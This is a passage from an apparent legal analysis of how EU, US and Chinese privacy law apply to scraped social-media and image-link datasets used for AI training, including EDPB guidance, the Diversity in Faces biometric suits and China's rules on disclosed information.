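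LAION may have data-protection duties over its links even though, as it correctly said in response to the request about Lapine's medical photos, it was not hosting the images. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a search engine is a controller for the links it shows. It may have to remove a link from the results for someone's name even if the page itself can lawfully stay online. Unlike a search engine, an image list doesn't build a page of results about a named person. But its makers chose the rows and can delete any of them, so they probably have at least as much control over their links as Google has.

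In another case, the Court found that an organisation can be a joint controller without access to the data. Those who publish lists of image addresses can therefore be responsible even if they never keep an image. It is less clear whether they share responsibility for other people's downloads. A university that publishes a list and never hears from its users probably does not share that responsibility. CommonPool's curators may be closer to being joint controllers, since they also set the competition's model and training code and supplied the download script.

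### Legal basis

A controller needs one of six legal bases before it collects personal data. The EDPB thinks consent will rarely work for scraping, because a collector has no direct relationship with most of the people whose data it collects and can't ask them all. It also says that people don't consent to scraping for a particular purpose by posting their data on a public page, and that a website's lack of a robots.txt file doesn't count as consent either.

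Private organisations usually rely on legitimate interest, which has three conditions:

1. The controller or someone else must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest. The EDPB gives developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example, so a company building a chatbot should meet this condition easily.
2. The processing must be necessary. If synthetic or pseudonymised data would work equally well, the controller should use them.
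3. People's interests and rights must not outweigh the controller's interest. This is the balancing test, and it is where the three privacy practices matter most.

People's reasonable expectations are part of the balancing test. In one of the EDPB's examples, a freely accessible platform tells its users that it allows scraping, so they can reasonably expect developers to scrape the data they upload. In another, the platform blocks scrapers with robots.txt and CAPTCHA tests and states that it doesn't allow AI training on its users' data, so users can't reasonably expect scraping for that purpose.

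Most social-media users fall between these examples. The EDPB's rule of thumb is that people are more likely to expect others to process their data if they made it visible to everyone themselves. This helps researchers who check visibility settings, but only with data about the person who posted. Mei's father never posted anything, and a Facebook commenter may not have chosen who could see the comment.

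The EDPB lists collecting only freely accessible data as a safeguard that can help in the balancing test, but it defines such data more strictly than many dataset papers do. Its definition excludes anything that requires a login. That would rule out the Discord messages that Aquino and colleagues gathered if, as Discord says, the messages were accessed through user accounts. The definition also excludes data that people couldn't reasonably know was accessible. The EDPB's example is the extra detail, such as timestamps, that a technical interface gives a program but an ordinary user doesn't see.

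No single safeguard decides the balancing test. In one example, a company collects public voice recordings for a voice-generation tool and takes no measures to protect them or prevent misuse. The EDPB says this company can't rely on legitimate interest. In another, the developer of a text model takes many precautions, and the EDPB thinks the test will generally favour the developer. The table compares some of those precautions with what Zheng and colleagues reported for MMChat.

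| The developer in the EDPB's example | MMChat |
|---|---|
| Uses only freely accessible sources where people have manifestly made the content public | Only "publicly visible" content, but no word on logins or on commenters' own settings |
| Limits memorisation and the reproduction of training text | Not mentioned in the privacy statement |
| Helps people exercise their rights | A way to leave in the preprint, but not in the published paper |
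| Names its sources in a public privacy policy | Weibo in the preprint, an unnamed Chinese platform in the published paper |

The developer in the example also excludes copyrighted material unless the rights holders have left it open to text mining. The example shows what would generally be enough, not the minimum, so the comparison doesn't prove that MMChat is unlawful. But MMChat's published paper is of much help only for the first row, and even there it leaves out important details.

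### Collecting no more than necessary

Data minimisation means a controller may collect only the personal data it needs. The EDPB says this doesn't rule out training on large volumes of data, but controllers have to decide what they need before scraping begins. They should consider synthetic data, set precise collection criteria, and exclude sites that are used mainly by minors or that clearly oppose scraping.

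The pattern filtering that the EDPB recommends is also part of data minimisation, so controllers should normally do it anyway. This limits how much it helps in the balancing test, because the EDPB warns controllers not to treat a measure as an extra safeguard if the GDPR already requires it. A developer that has removed phone numbers may still need to do more if people's interests outweigh its own.

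MMChat shows why the timing matters. Zheng and colleagues discarded almost all the dialogues they had collected, mostly because the photos came with text. A program could have checked for that text before saving a post and its comments, which would have avoided storing most of the conversations the main version didn't need. The researchers also wanted a larger set for other people's models, but they would still have to explain why that set had to include millions of real conversations.

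Publishing only image addresses does little for minimisation, because other people still make copies with the download script.

### Telling people

When a controller gets personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned, it normally has to inform that person within a month. The GDPR allows exceptions, including when informing each person is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

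In the first example, a developer collects a very large volume of social-media pages and forum posts going back 20 years. The data contain no direct identifiers and may concern millions of people whom the developer cannot contact. The developer can publish a notice on its website instead of writing to each person, but should also take other precautions, such as leaving out pages where people are directly identifiable.

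The other developer wants a model that can complete text in the style of a particular group. It collects two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people, along with their full names, email addresses and participant numbers. This developer has to inform each member individually, because the group is small, the posts are recent and it already has their email addresses.

Social-media corpora often have features of both examples. RedCaps includes usernames, so users could in principle be messaged individually. But the dataset has millions of posts going back to 2008, and Reddit would likely treat the messages as spam, so Desai and colleagues probably had a good case for publishing a general notice instead. The case would be weaker for someone who collected last month's posts from a few hundred accounts, even if those posts were public.

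Scrubbing account names can also make it harder to notify people, because the researchers no longer know whom to write to. The GDPR doesn't require controllers to keep or collect identifiers just to comply with its rules. But a program that visits people's accounts has their account names at that moment. By the reasoning in *EDPS v SRB*, researchers who could have sent notice before deleting the names probably can't use the deletion as an excuse for not sending it.

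A controller who doesn't notify people individually must still publish the information. The public notice should cover the kinds of data, the purpose, the legal basis, people's rights and the precise sources. The published papers on MMDialog and MMChat don't name the platforms, so a Weibo user who read the MMChat paper couldn't tell whether it concerned them.

The EDPB also recommends publishing the domain names and addresses of the scraped pages in a searchable form, with the collection dates. This would help people like Lapine find out that they are in a corpus. But an address can identify an account, as it did in the Mastodon dataset, so publishing it can also let others find out who is in the corpus.

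The EDPB doesn't explain how to reconcile this recommendation with its test for anonymity. It calls full addresses good practice "where possible", so a controller can choose something less revealing. For example, the controller could publish domain names and dates, and provide a form for checking whether a particular address is in the corpus. But confirming that someone's post is in a collection from a Reddit community for LGBT people could out them, so the form for such a corpus should first ask users to show that the account is theirs.

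### Sensitive data and "manifestly made public"

The GDPR generally prohibits processing special category data, which include data on health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. To process them, a controller needs both a legal basis and an exception to this prohibition. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". Under the standard set by the Court of Justice, not every public post qualifies, though researchers often assume it does.

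In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court considered how Meta combined Facebook accounts with information about users' activity on other websites and apps. It held that people don't make sensitive data public just by visiting a site, such as a dating site. If they type something in or click a "like" or "share" button, the exception for data made public applies only if they had explicitly chosen beforehand to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of people. They can make that choice through individual settings, if they select them with full knowledge of the facts. If a site has no such settings, users must have been clearly informed and explicitly agreed that anyone with access to the site could see what they entered.

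Visibility settings therefore matter a great deal in law, but a "public" label may not be enough. Suppose three people write about having depression:

- A Mastodon user normally posts to followers, but picks "public" for this message because they want to help strangers. The exception very probably applies.
- An X user has never opened the settings, so their account is public by default. A collector would struggle to show that this person made an explicit and informed choice.
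- A Facebook user comments on a friend's public post. The friend chose the audience, so the exception probably doesn't apply unless Facebook clearly warned the commenter and the commenter agreed.

Most collectors can't distinguish these people using only their posts. An account that mixes public and quiet public posts gives somewhat better evidence, because its owner evidently knows how to use the visibility menu.

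The exception also covers only data that people make public about themselves. Mei chose a public account and told strangers about her father's heart pills, but this doesn't mean her father made his health data public. The same is true of Jun's mother. The EDPB notes that, under the Court's ruling in the *Meta* case, a controller must treat a whole dataset as special category data if the special category data in it can't be separated from the rest.

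Large-scale collectors can't avoid picking up some sensitive data by accident. To address this, the EDPB draws on *GC and Others* (2019), in which four people wanted Google to remove links from the search results for their names. The Court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, Google had to check a link when someone asked, rather than check the whole web in advance.

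The EDPB thinks that the same reasoning can sometimes cover the incidental collection of sensitive data for AI training. A controller would have to show that:

1. its work is relevantly similar to that of a search engine
2. it collected the sensitive data only incidentally and had no intention of using them
3. it was difficult or impossible to tell in advance whether the sources contained such data
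4. it took measures within its powers to prevent their collection and spread.

Those measures include filters before collection, immediate deletion of any sensitive data found later, deletion when someone makes a plausible request, and tests of whether the trained model reveals such data. The EDPB stresses that this is not a general exemption.

A dialogue corpus like MMChat would have trouble meeting the conditions. Anyone who copies people's conversations with friends can expect some to mention illness, even without knowing which ones. Publishing the corpus then spreads any sensitive data its makers missed. A company would have a better argument if it kept its corpus private, deleted sensitive passages as it found them and tested its model. Researchers who publish a corpus might have to rely on the rules for research instead.

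### Objection and erasure

When a controller relies on legitimate interest or a public-interest task, people can object to the use of their data for reasons specific to their situation. The controller must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh theirs. People can also ask for erasure, for example after a successful objection or if the controller never had a legal basis.

Hiding a post or deleting a photo is only a limited substitute for these rights, and the GDPR doesn't require people to change their public posts to object. They may want to keep a photo online for friends and still refuse its use for training.

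The makers of a dataset that releases image addresses instead of images have to delete the whole row to erase data, including any caption or dialogue. If they have made the data public, they must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the erasure request. Pchatbot's application forms would show its makers whom to tell, but MMChat's makers have no such list because its download links are open.

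If a scrubbed corpus doesn't show which conversations belong to the person making a request, the GDPR suspends several of that person's rights, including erasure, until they supply enough information to find the data. Mei could do this by quoting her conversation or giving the photo's address. LAION's removal form requires the photo's metadata to include the person's name, which is hard to reconcile with the GDPR because the photo's address would be enough to find the row. The form's restriction to European citizens also looks doubtful because LAION is based in Germany, so Lapine could probably have made a request from California.

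The EDPB acknowledges that developers can't easily erase personal data from a trained model with current techniques. It therefore suggests that controllers let people object before collection, for instance by adding themselves to an opt-out list. The list would contain account names or other details that identify people on each platform, so the controller would need to keep it secure.

### Rules for a university lab

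The scraping draft doesn't cover public bodies, but a public university still has to follow the GDPR. Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interest when they carry out their official tasks, so a public university will usually rely on a public-interest task, such as research, that national or EU law assigns to it. A private university or a company lab can use legitimate interest. Alibaba, Samsung and Utrecht University might therefore have needed to consider different legal bases for the same project.

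The GDPR also relaxes several duties for scientific research:

| Duty | What a research team may do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reuse data it already holds for research | It still needs safeguards and must have collected the data lawfully |
| Storage | Keep data for longer | Only for research, archiving or statistics |
| Notice | Skip individual notice if it would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research | It must protect people in other ways, including with a public notice |
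| Special categories | Process them if national or EU law allows it for research | The processing must be necessary and proportionate |
| Objection | Refuse if the processing is necessary for a public-interest task | It needs to show why |
| Erasure | Refuse if deletion would prevent or seriously impair the research | Removing one person from a large corpus will rarely do so |

All of this depends on safeguards. Researchers must collect no more data than they need, pseudonymise the data if their study allows it, and use data that don't identify anyone if those would serve the purpose. National law specifies some of the details. Dutch law, for example, allows research with special category data without consent if the research serves a public interest, asking for explicit consent would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and safeguards protect people's privacy. A Dutch lab could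 plausibly meet these conditions for a study of how families cope with medication, but it would have more trouble meeting them for a general chatbot corpus in which the health data serve no purpose.

These rules apply to research, whoever carries it out. Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026) says the EDPB's draft Guidelines 1/2026 cover academic, public-sector and commercial research, including research that uses AI or large datasets. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 25 June 2026. Sidley's *Scientific Research and the GDPR* (2026), written mainly for life-science companies, describes a shift towards stricter expectations on governance and accountability.

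A company that downloads a university's corpus to build a commercial chatbot needs its own legal basis and can't rely on the university's research purpose. The university also weakens its own claim to the research rules if it says that the data are only for research but lets anyone download them with two lines of code. An application form would deter some users, but would help the university show that the data were going to researchers.

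### Private messages

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* of 4 December 2026 concerns AI agents that users connect to their email or direct messages. Several companies had planned to train models on data that these agents extracted from private messages. The regulator told them that this would breach the GDPR, and they have committed not to do it.

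The regulator was partly concerned about the other people in the conversation, who probably don't know that an agent is reading their messages. Friends of the WeChat volunteers in Bi and colleagues' project may be in a similar position. However, the regulator's statement doesn't mention donated records, and a small research project with informed consent is very different from a company collecting messages through an agent.

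The Data Protection Commission also told the companies that they may use special category data for training only in full compliance with the GDPR, and said talks on this were continuing. Its statement is a regulator's view, not a court ruling. It gives no guidance on posts limited to followers, which may reach a few close friends or thousands of strangers.

### Objections to the scraping draft

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, wants the draft's rules to be stricter, while practitioners say that some of its duties are impossible to meet.

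The draft gives some support to both complaints. A notice on a developer's website may satisfy the law yet reach almost nobody whose posts are in the corpus. The EDPB's use of *GC and Others* is also generous to developers, because a search engine must cover the whole web to be useful, while a developer can leave out sources such as a forum about depression.

Practitioners can point out that the EDPB itself admits that collectors often can't tell whether they have picked up sensitive data until after the scraping, and that it may be impossible to keep data from varied sources accurate. For example, nobody can check whether a stranger's father really hid his pills in the plant pots. But a collector that can't meet a duty for the whole web may be able to meet it for a smaller, better-documented set of sources. The difficulty comes partly from collecting so much, and it affects a company that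 wants the whole web far more than a lab that needs 120,000 dialogues about photos.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change some of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. One amendment, Article 88c, would state that organisations can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI.

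The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, first rejected the article and then accepted a version of it. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported explicit opposition to it in a compromise text. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a text of 21 May also deleted it. But the position that the member states agreed on 21 October, announced in the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026), includes a similar provision, Article 88bis.

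Commentators disagree about how much the proposed article would change. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that AI companies often rely on legitimate interest already, and that the article would settle a legal argument about whether they may. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation" and argues that the law would assume that a company's interest outweighs people's rights. The Council's text refers to the right to object, but noyb notes that this right would apply anyway.

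Protection for the people in a corpus would depend mainly on whether the balancing test still had any force. If it did, a developer would still have to consider factors such as login walls, people's expectations and the sensitivity of the data. If noyb is right, those safeguards would matter much less, and respecting visibility settings would become closer to optional.

The rules on sensitive ("special category") data may change too. The Commission proposed a new exception for using such data in AI development. A revised draft, described in Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, would not have let developers use the exception for data from users' prompts. It would have let them protect sensitive data from further use instead of erasing it, if erasing it meant re-engineering the model. Such a rule would be easier for developers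 to follow than the EDPB's reading of *GC and Others*, but would leave some people's health data in the model.

The Council would keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The EDPB's test for anonymity would therefore probably survive. None of this is law yet. Cornelißen reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which it must negotiate with the Council and the Commission. Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

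### The three practices set against the duties

Under the law as it stands in December 2026, each practice helps with some duties and has little effect on others.

| Duty | Collecting only what everyone can see | Scrubbing phone numbers and emails | Publishing image addresses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the data are personal | No effect, since public data can be personal | Rarely makes a whole dialogue corpus anonymous | An address that leads to a person is personal data |
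| Taking responsibility as controller | No effect | No effect | The makers answer for the list, and each downloader for its own copies |
| Legal basis | Helps in the balancing test, but is not consent | Helps a little, since minimisation usually requires it anyway | Helps a little by limiting the copies that the makers distribute |
| Minimisation | Keeps out private posts, but not unnecessary public ones | Directly helps | Limits the makers' distribution, but not other people's downloads |
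| Notice | Does not replace it | Can make individual notice harder | Lets people look for their photos, but may expose their accounts |
| Special categories | Enough only for data about the poster, and only after an explicit, informed choice | Misses most sensitive content | No effect on the text or on photos that are still online |
| Objection and erasure | Respects only choices made before collection | Can make a person's data harder to find on request | Stops later downloads of deleted photos, but leaves the row in place |

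## How the United States and China treat public posts

If researchers collect only publicly visible posts, much of the corpus may fall outside California's general privacy law. They would still need a legal basis in the EU. Chinese law allows others to use information that people have disclosed, but only within a reasonable scope, and the people who disclosed it can refuse.

### What counts as publicly available in California and Oregon

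In the United States, general rules on personal data come mainly from state laws, each of which protects that state's residents. California's Consumer Privacy Act covers for-profit businesses that operate there and meet a threshold, such as annual revenue above about $25 million. Oregon's law covers organisations that handle data on at least 100,000 Oregonians, and has included non-profits since 2025. As Hong and colleagues note, academics who only compile a dataset will often fall outside such laws, so the exemption for public information matters most to companies that train on the dataset.

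California's exemption was once narrow. A 2019 bill, the California Legislature's *AB874*, defined "publicly available" as information from government records. Voters widened the definition in 2020. Information is now publicly available, and therefore not personal information, if any of these is true:

1. It lawfully comes from government records.
2. It comes from widely distributed media, or the business "has a reasonable basis to believe" that the person lawfully made it available to the general public.
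3. Someone to whom the person disclosed it has made it available, and the person had not restricted it to a specific audience.

According to a legislative summary in the California Legislature's *AB 1008* (2023), the law also exempts lawfully obtained, truthful information on matters of public concern. But biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge never counts as publicly available.

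Oregon's privacy law exempts government records, widely distributed media, and data that a controller "reasonably has understood" to have been lawfully made public by a consumer. It has no separate clause for information that other people pass on.

If a Californian tells only followers about an illness and one of them copies the post to a public page, California's third route does not apply, because the original author restricted the audience. Oregon's law would probably lead to the same result for an Oregonian, because that person never made the information available to the public.

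Suppose the Californian tells a friend about the illness over lunch, without asking for secrecy, and the friend posts about it publicly. A business could argue under the third route that the information is publicly available. In the EU, the exception for sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public" would not apply, because the person who is ill published nothing.

Hong and colleagues read the third route as excluding anything shared with a limited audience. The wording is narrower than that, because it adds a category to the exemption with a condition that applies only to that category. The difference seldom matters for followers-only posts, because a business would struggle to show a reasonable basis for thinking they were meant for everyone.

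### Should the exemption be narrower?

Hong and colleagues argue that indiscriminate scraping cannot meet the "reasonable basis" standard because an automated program doesn't establish whether someone posted a page deliberately, leaked it or meant it for a small group. This argument is persuasive for a résumé on an image-hosting site, where a collector often can't tell who uploaded it. It is less persuasive for a post that anyone can read without logging in, on a platform whose users know that posts are public. Under both statutes, the test is whether the person made the information available to the public, and someone can do that without foreseeing AI training.

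They also argue that companies need consent to use children's data in Oregon, even data scraped from a public site. But they acknowledge that the consent rule covers only personal data, which under Oregon's law excludes publicly available information. The law refers to data made public by "a consumer", so it is unclear whether a parent's post about a child would count as publicly available.

Because they think the current wording invites abuse, Hong and colleagues propose a replacement. Scraped data would lose the exemption unless the collector could prove that:

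- the person explicitly made the data public with no audience restriction
- the person knew about and intended unrestricted reuse
- the platform's terms clearly authorised scraping and reuse.

Sensitive data would never qualify. Collectors would have to record their sources and reasoning. Without specific consent, they could not presume that AI training was compatible with the original context.

Almost no one who collects social-media posts could prove the second point without asking the people who wrote them. The proposal is stricter here than EU law, which sometimes allows scraping on the basis of legitimate interest.

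One argument for keeping a broad exemption is free speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech and struck down Vermont's limits on selling and using pharmacy records for marketing. A state that restricts the use of facts people have already published may therefore face a constitutional challenge.

The other reason is that a rule based on the method of collection could also cover research and archiving. A web archive copies pages with much the same tools as a company building a training corpus, and Hong and colleagues ran an automated script on millions of addresses to find out what CommonPool contained. Legislators could write exceptions for such work, but they would have to decide whether to exempt a company that audits its competitor's data.

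Free-speech rights don't protect every use of a public photo. Clearview AI scraped more than three billion images and extracted facial measurements from them. According to Inside Privacy's *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview AI*, the company argued that Illinois's biometric law violated the First Amendment by hindering its use of public photographs. The court refused to dismiss the claims on that ground, but this early ruling did not decide the case.

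### Diversity in Faces

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires private organisations to get a written release before they collect biometric identifiers such as scans of face geometry. It also prohibits them from selling or profiting from the data. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. The law has no general exemption for material that anyone can see online, though its definition of a biometric identifier excludes photographs.

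Two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, tested the law in five suits over Diversity in Faces, a dataset that IBM made from photos on the sharing site Flickr. Federal judge James Robart described its history in the suit against Microsoft. In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, released a dataset of about 100 million photos from the site's users. IBM researchers selected one million of them and applied ten "coding schemes", covering such things as distances between facial features, symmetry, skin colour and predicted age. They wanted to help other researchers measure the diversity of their datasets, because face recognition worked less well for women and people with darker skin.

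IBM released these annotations, including the facial measurements, with links to the Flickr photos rather than the image files. Access was free, but researchers had to complete a questionnaire and agree to use the dataset only for non-commercial research and not to identify anyone. IBM then checked the request and emailed a temporary download link.

The dataset included at least 61 of Vance's nearly 19,000 public photos and 24 of Janecyk's 1,669. Vance appeared in some of his, but others showed people whose home state he didn't know. Janecyk had photographed strangers on the streets of Chicago. As with a comment thread, the data often included people other than the person who chose to publish it.

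In *Vance v. IBM*, the plaintiffs claimed that IBM had collected, profited from and disclosed their biometric data without consent. IBM replied that the law exempts photographs and information derived from them. Judge Kocoras (2020) rejected that argument and, following an earlier case, reasoned that the identifier is the set of measurements, whatever medium they come from. IBM could therefore face a claim for measuring faces in photos that their owners had made public.

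In that ruling, the court let most of the suit continue, but at that stage it had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true. It dismissed a claim that IBM had no public data-retention schedule because the plaintiffs lacked standing to bring it in federal court. It did not yet decide whether IBM had done enough in Illinois for the state's law to apply.

| Defendant | Connection with the dataset | How the suit ended |
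|---|---|---|
| IBM | Made and distributed it | The plaintiffs dropped the claims permanently in May 2023 |
| FaceFirst | Accused over the same dataset | The plaintiffs dropped the claims permanently in October 2023 |
| Microsoft | A contractor and an intern downloaded it | Judgment for Microsoft without a trial, October 2022 |
| Amazon | Accused of building it into a face-recognition service | Judgment for Amazon without a trial, October 2022 |
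| Google | Accused of using it to improve face recognition | Settlement, October 2025 |

MLex's *Plaintiffs in US IBM facial-recognition privacy case agree to drop claims* (2023) reported the end of the IBM suit, and Google (2024) described the outcomes of the other suits in a motion to dismiss the one against it. Because the IBM case ended before trial, no court decided whether IBM had broken the law by making or distributing the dataset.

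In *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation*, Robart (2022) decided the case on geography, holding that any link between Microsoft's conduct and Illinois was too slight. The contractor had downloaded the dataset in Washington state and the intern in New York. Both looked at some photos and judged them unsuitable. Microsoft might have stored encrypted fragments in a Chicago data centre, but the relevant clause regulates obtaining biometric data, not storing it.

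The facts also show the limits of an access form. IBM's terms allowed only non-commercial research, yet the contractor was looking for photos to evaluate face-recognition technology that Microsoft was considering buying. Microsoft later couldn't confirm whether it had stored that copy, or where.

Microsoft argued that the contractor had used only photo addresses, sample photos and the positions of faces, and that none of these are biometric identifiers. Robart found no evidence that Microsoft had used or benefited from the plaintiffs' biometric data, but did not rule separately on whether face positions count as biometric identifiers. The case therefore doesn't settle how the law treats a list that marks where faces are but doesn't include measurements of them.

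Amazon won on similar grounds. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports that the court found no evidence that employees had downloaded, reviewed or evaluated the dataset in Illinois. The court also found that they hadn't used the annotations, or used the dataset to train or improve Amazon's technology. Neither ruling establishes that a company may freely train on such data.

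The case against Google went further. Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the biometric claims in March 2024 because the plaintiffs hadn't described any relevant conduct in Illinois. They amended the complaint to say that Google employees worked on Pixel phones in its Chicago offices. Google replied that this had nothing to do with how it had allegedly obtained the dataset. In December 2024 the judge still let the consent and unjust-enrichment claims proceed, but not the claim of illegal profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flickr Users Advance Google Privacy Suit Over IBM Photo Database* (2024).

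The parties settled ten months later on undisclosed terms, according to MLex's *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set* (2025). Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias* adds that they had 60 days to complete their obligations. The case shows that a company can face years of litigation over a dataset it didn't make, although a settlement isn't a finding of liability.

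### China's rule on disclosed information

China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect on 1 November 2021. A public post remains personal information under this law, so the collector still has duties. Article 13 allows organisations to process information without consent if people have disclosed it themselves or someone else has lawfully disclosed it. Article 27 sets three limits:

- The processing must stay within a reasonable scope.
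- It must stop if the person has clearly refused.
- The organisation needs consent if the processing has a major effect on the person's rights and interests.

The law doesn't define "reasonable scope". A study of how conversations change topic would probably be easier to defend than a chatbot that imitates one named user, even if both used the same posts.

Under Chinese law, someone who refuses the processing of their public posts doesn't have to give a reason, unlike someone in the EU who objects to processing based on legitimate interest. Chinese law also generally requires organisations to inform people before processing their data, without an exception like the GDPR's for disproportionate effort. It is unclear how researchers who scrape millions of posts should do this.

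The law also does not define a "major effect". Using old posts to decide who gets a loan is a plausible example. Publishing someone's medical history could be another, even if all of it was already online.

Data about health, religion, biometrics and children under 14 count as sensitive personal information, which has stricter rules. Organisations can process it only with a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and strict protection. They generally also need separate consent, although the text is unclear about whether this applies to information that is already public.

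In China, as in the EU, removing phone numbers and email addresses doesn't normally exempt a corpus from the law. Only irreversibly anonymised information is exempt. China's category of de-identified information roughly matches the EU's pseudonymised data.

### Chinese rules for training data

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to use training data from lawful sources. If the data include personal information, the provider needs consent or another legal basis. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt research institutions and companies that develop generative AI without offering it to that public, though the Personal Information Protection Law may still apply to them.

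Since January 2025, China's Network Data Security Regulations have also required operators to delete or anonymise personal information that their automated tools unavoidably collect, if the information is unnecessary or the operator lacks legally required consent for it.

Two Chinese national standards took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T 45652-2025 covers the security of data for pre-training and fine-tuning, and GB/T 45654-2025 sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so neither is a law in itself, but companies still have reason to follow them because regulators can use them as a detailed benchmark for judging a service.

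The service standard developed from TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. Under that document, providers need consent or another legal ground before training on personal information, and separate consent or another legal ground for sensitive information. They must keep records of the data they collect themselves. They must not collect pages that a site has closed to crawlers through robots.txt, or personal information about people who have refused its collection.

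TC260-003 also requires a provider that trains on content from a list of web addresses to treat that content as data it collected itself. A company that runs the download script for an address-only release therefore can't rely on the list's licence alone. It needs its own collection records and must respect any refusal of collection at the source.

### One conversation under three systems

Suppose Mei lives in Chengdu and Jun in Sacramento. They have their conversation about the soup and the heart pills under Mei's public photo on a Chinese platform like Weibo. A public university in Finland and a large software company in California jointly collect the exchange for a chatbot corpus. They remove names and phone numbers, publish the text with the photo's web address, and state that they collected only publicly visible posts.

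The GDPR covers the university because it is established in the EU. The statement leaves out most of what the university would have to show, including its legal basis and its grounds for using the father's health data. The GDPR may not cover the company directly, since nobody in the conversation is in the EU and the company may have no establishment there. But the university would need a lawful way to transfer the data to California.

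California's law covers the company but not the Finnish university. In this conversation, it protects Jun, and her mother if she lives in California, but gives Mei and her father no rights. The company has a good argument that Jun's public comments are exempt, and the statement supports much of that argument. The exemption is less clear for the remark that Jun's mother also hid her pills, because it depends on how Jun learned this and whether her mother had restricted who could know.

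China's law can apply to organisations abroad if they process information about people in China to offer them products or services, or to analyse their behaviour. A chatbot for Chinese users would meet the first condition, but a corpus for studying grammar might meet neither. If the law applies, the team may use Mei's own words within a reasonable scope unless she has refused, for example on her profile. Her father's illness is sensitive information that he didn't disclose, and the statement doesn't address it.

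| Fact to establish | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the organisation is and what kind it is | An EU establishment brings the university in | It must be a business that operates there and meets a threshold | Processing inside China brings it in |
| Where the people are | Matters mainly for organisations outside the EU | Only residents have rights | Matters when the processing happens abroad |
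| What the corpus is for | Affects the legal basis and the research rules | Has little effect on the exemption | Can bring in a foreign team, and affects what is reasonable |
| Who disclosed the information | Crucial for sensitive data | Decides which route to the exemption is available | Affects whether the rule on disclosed information applies |

If a team member ran the collection program in Shanghai, China's law would apply whatever the corpus was for, and sending the file to Finland would count as an export of personal information. Under rules from March 2024, many organisations can export non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people a year without a special procedure. That exemption doesn't cover sensitive information, so the team might need a standard contract or certification because of the sentence about the heart pills.

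Illinois's biometric law could apply if the team collected a selfie posted from Chicago and measured the face in it. A court would then consider where the team obtained the photo and made the measurements, and whether it dealt directly with the person in Illinois.
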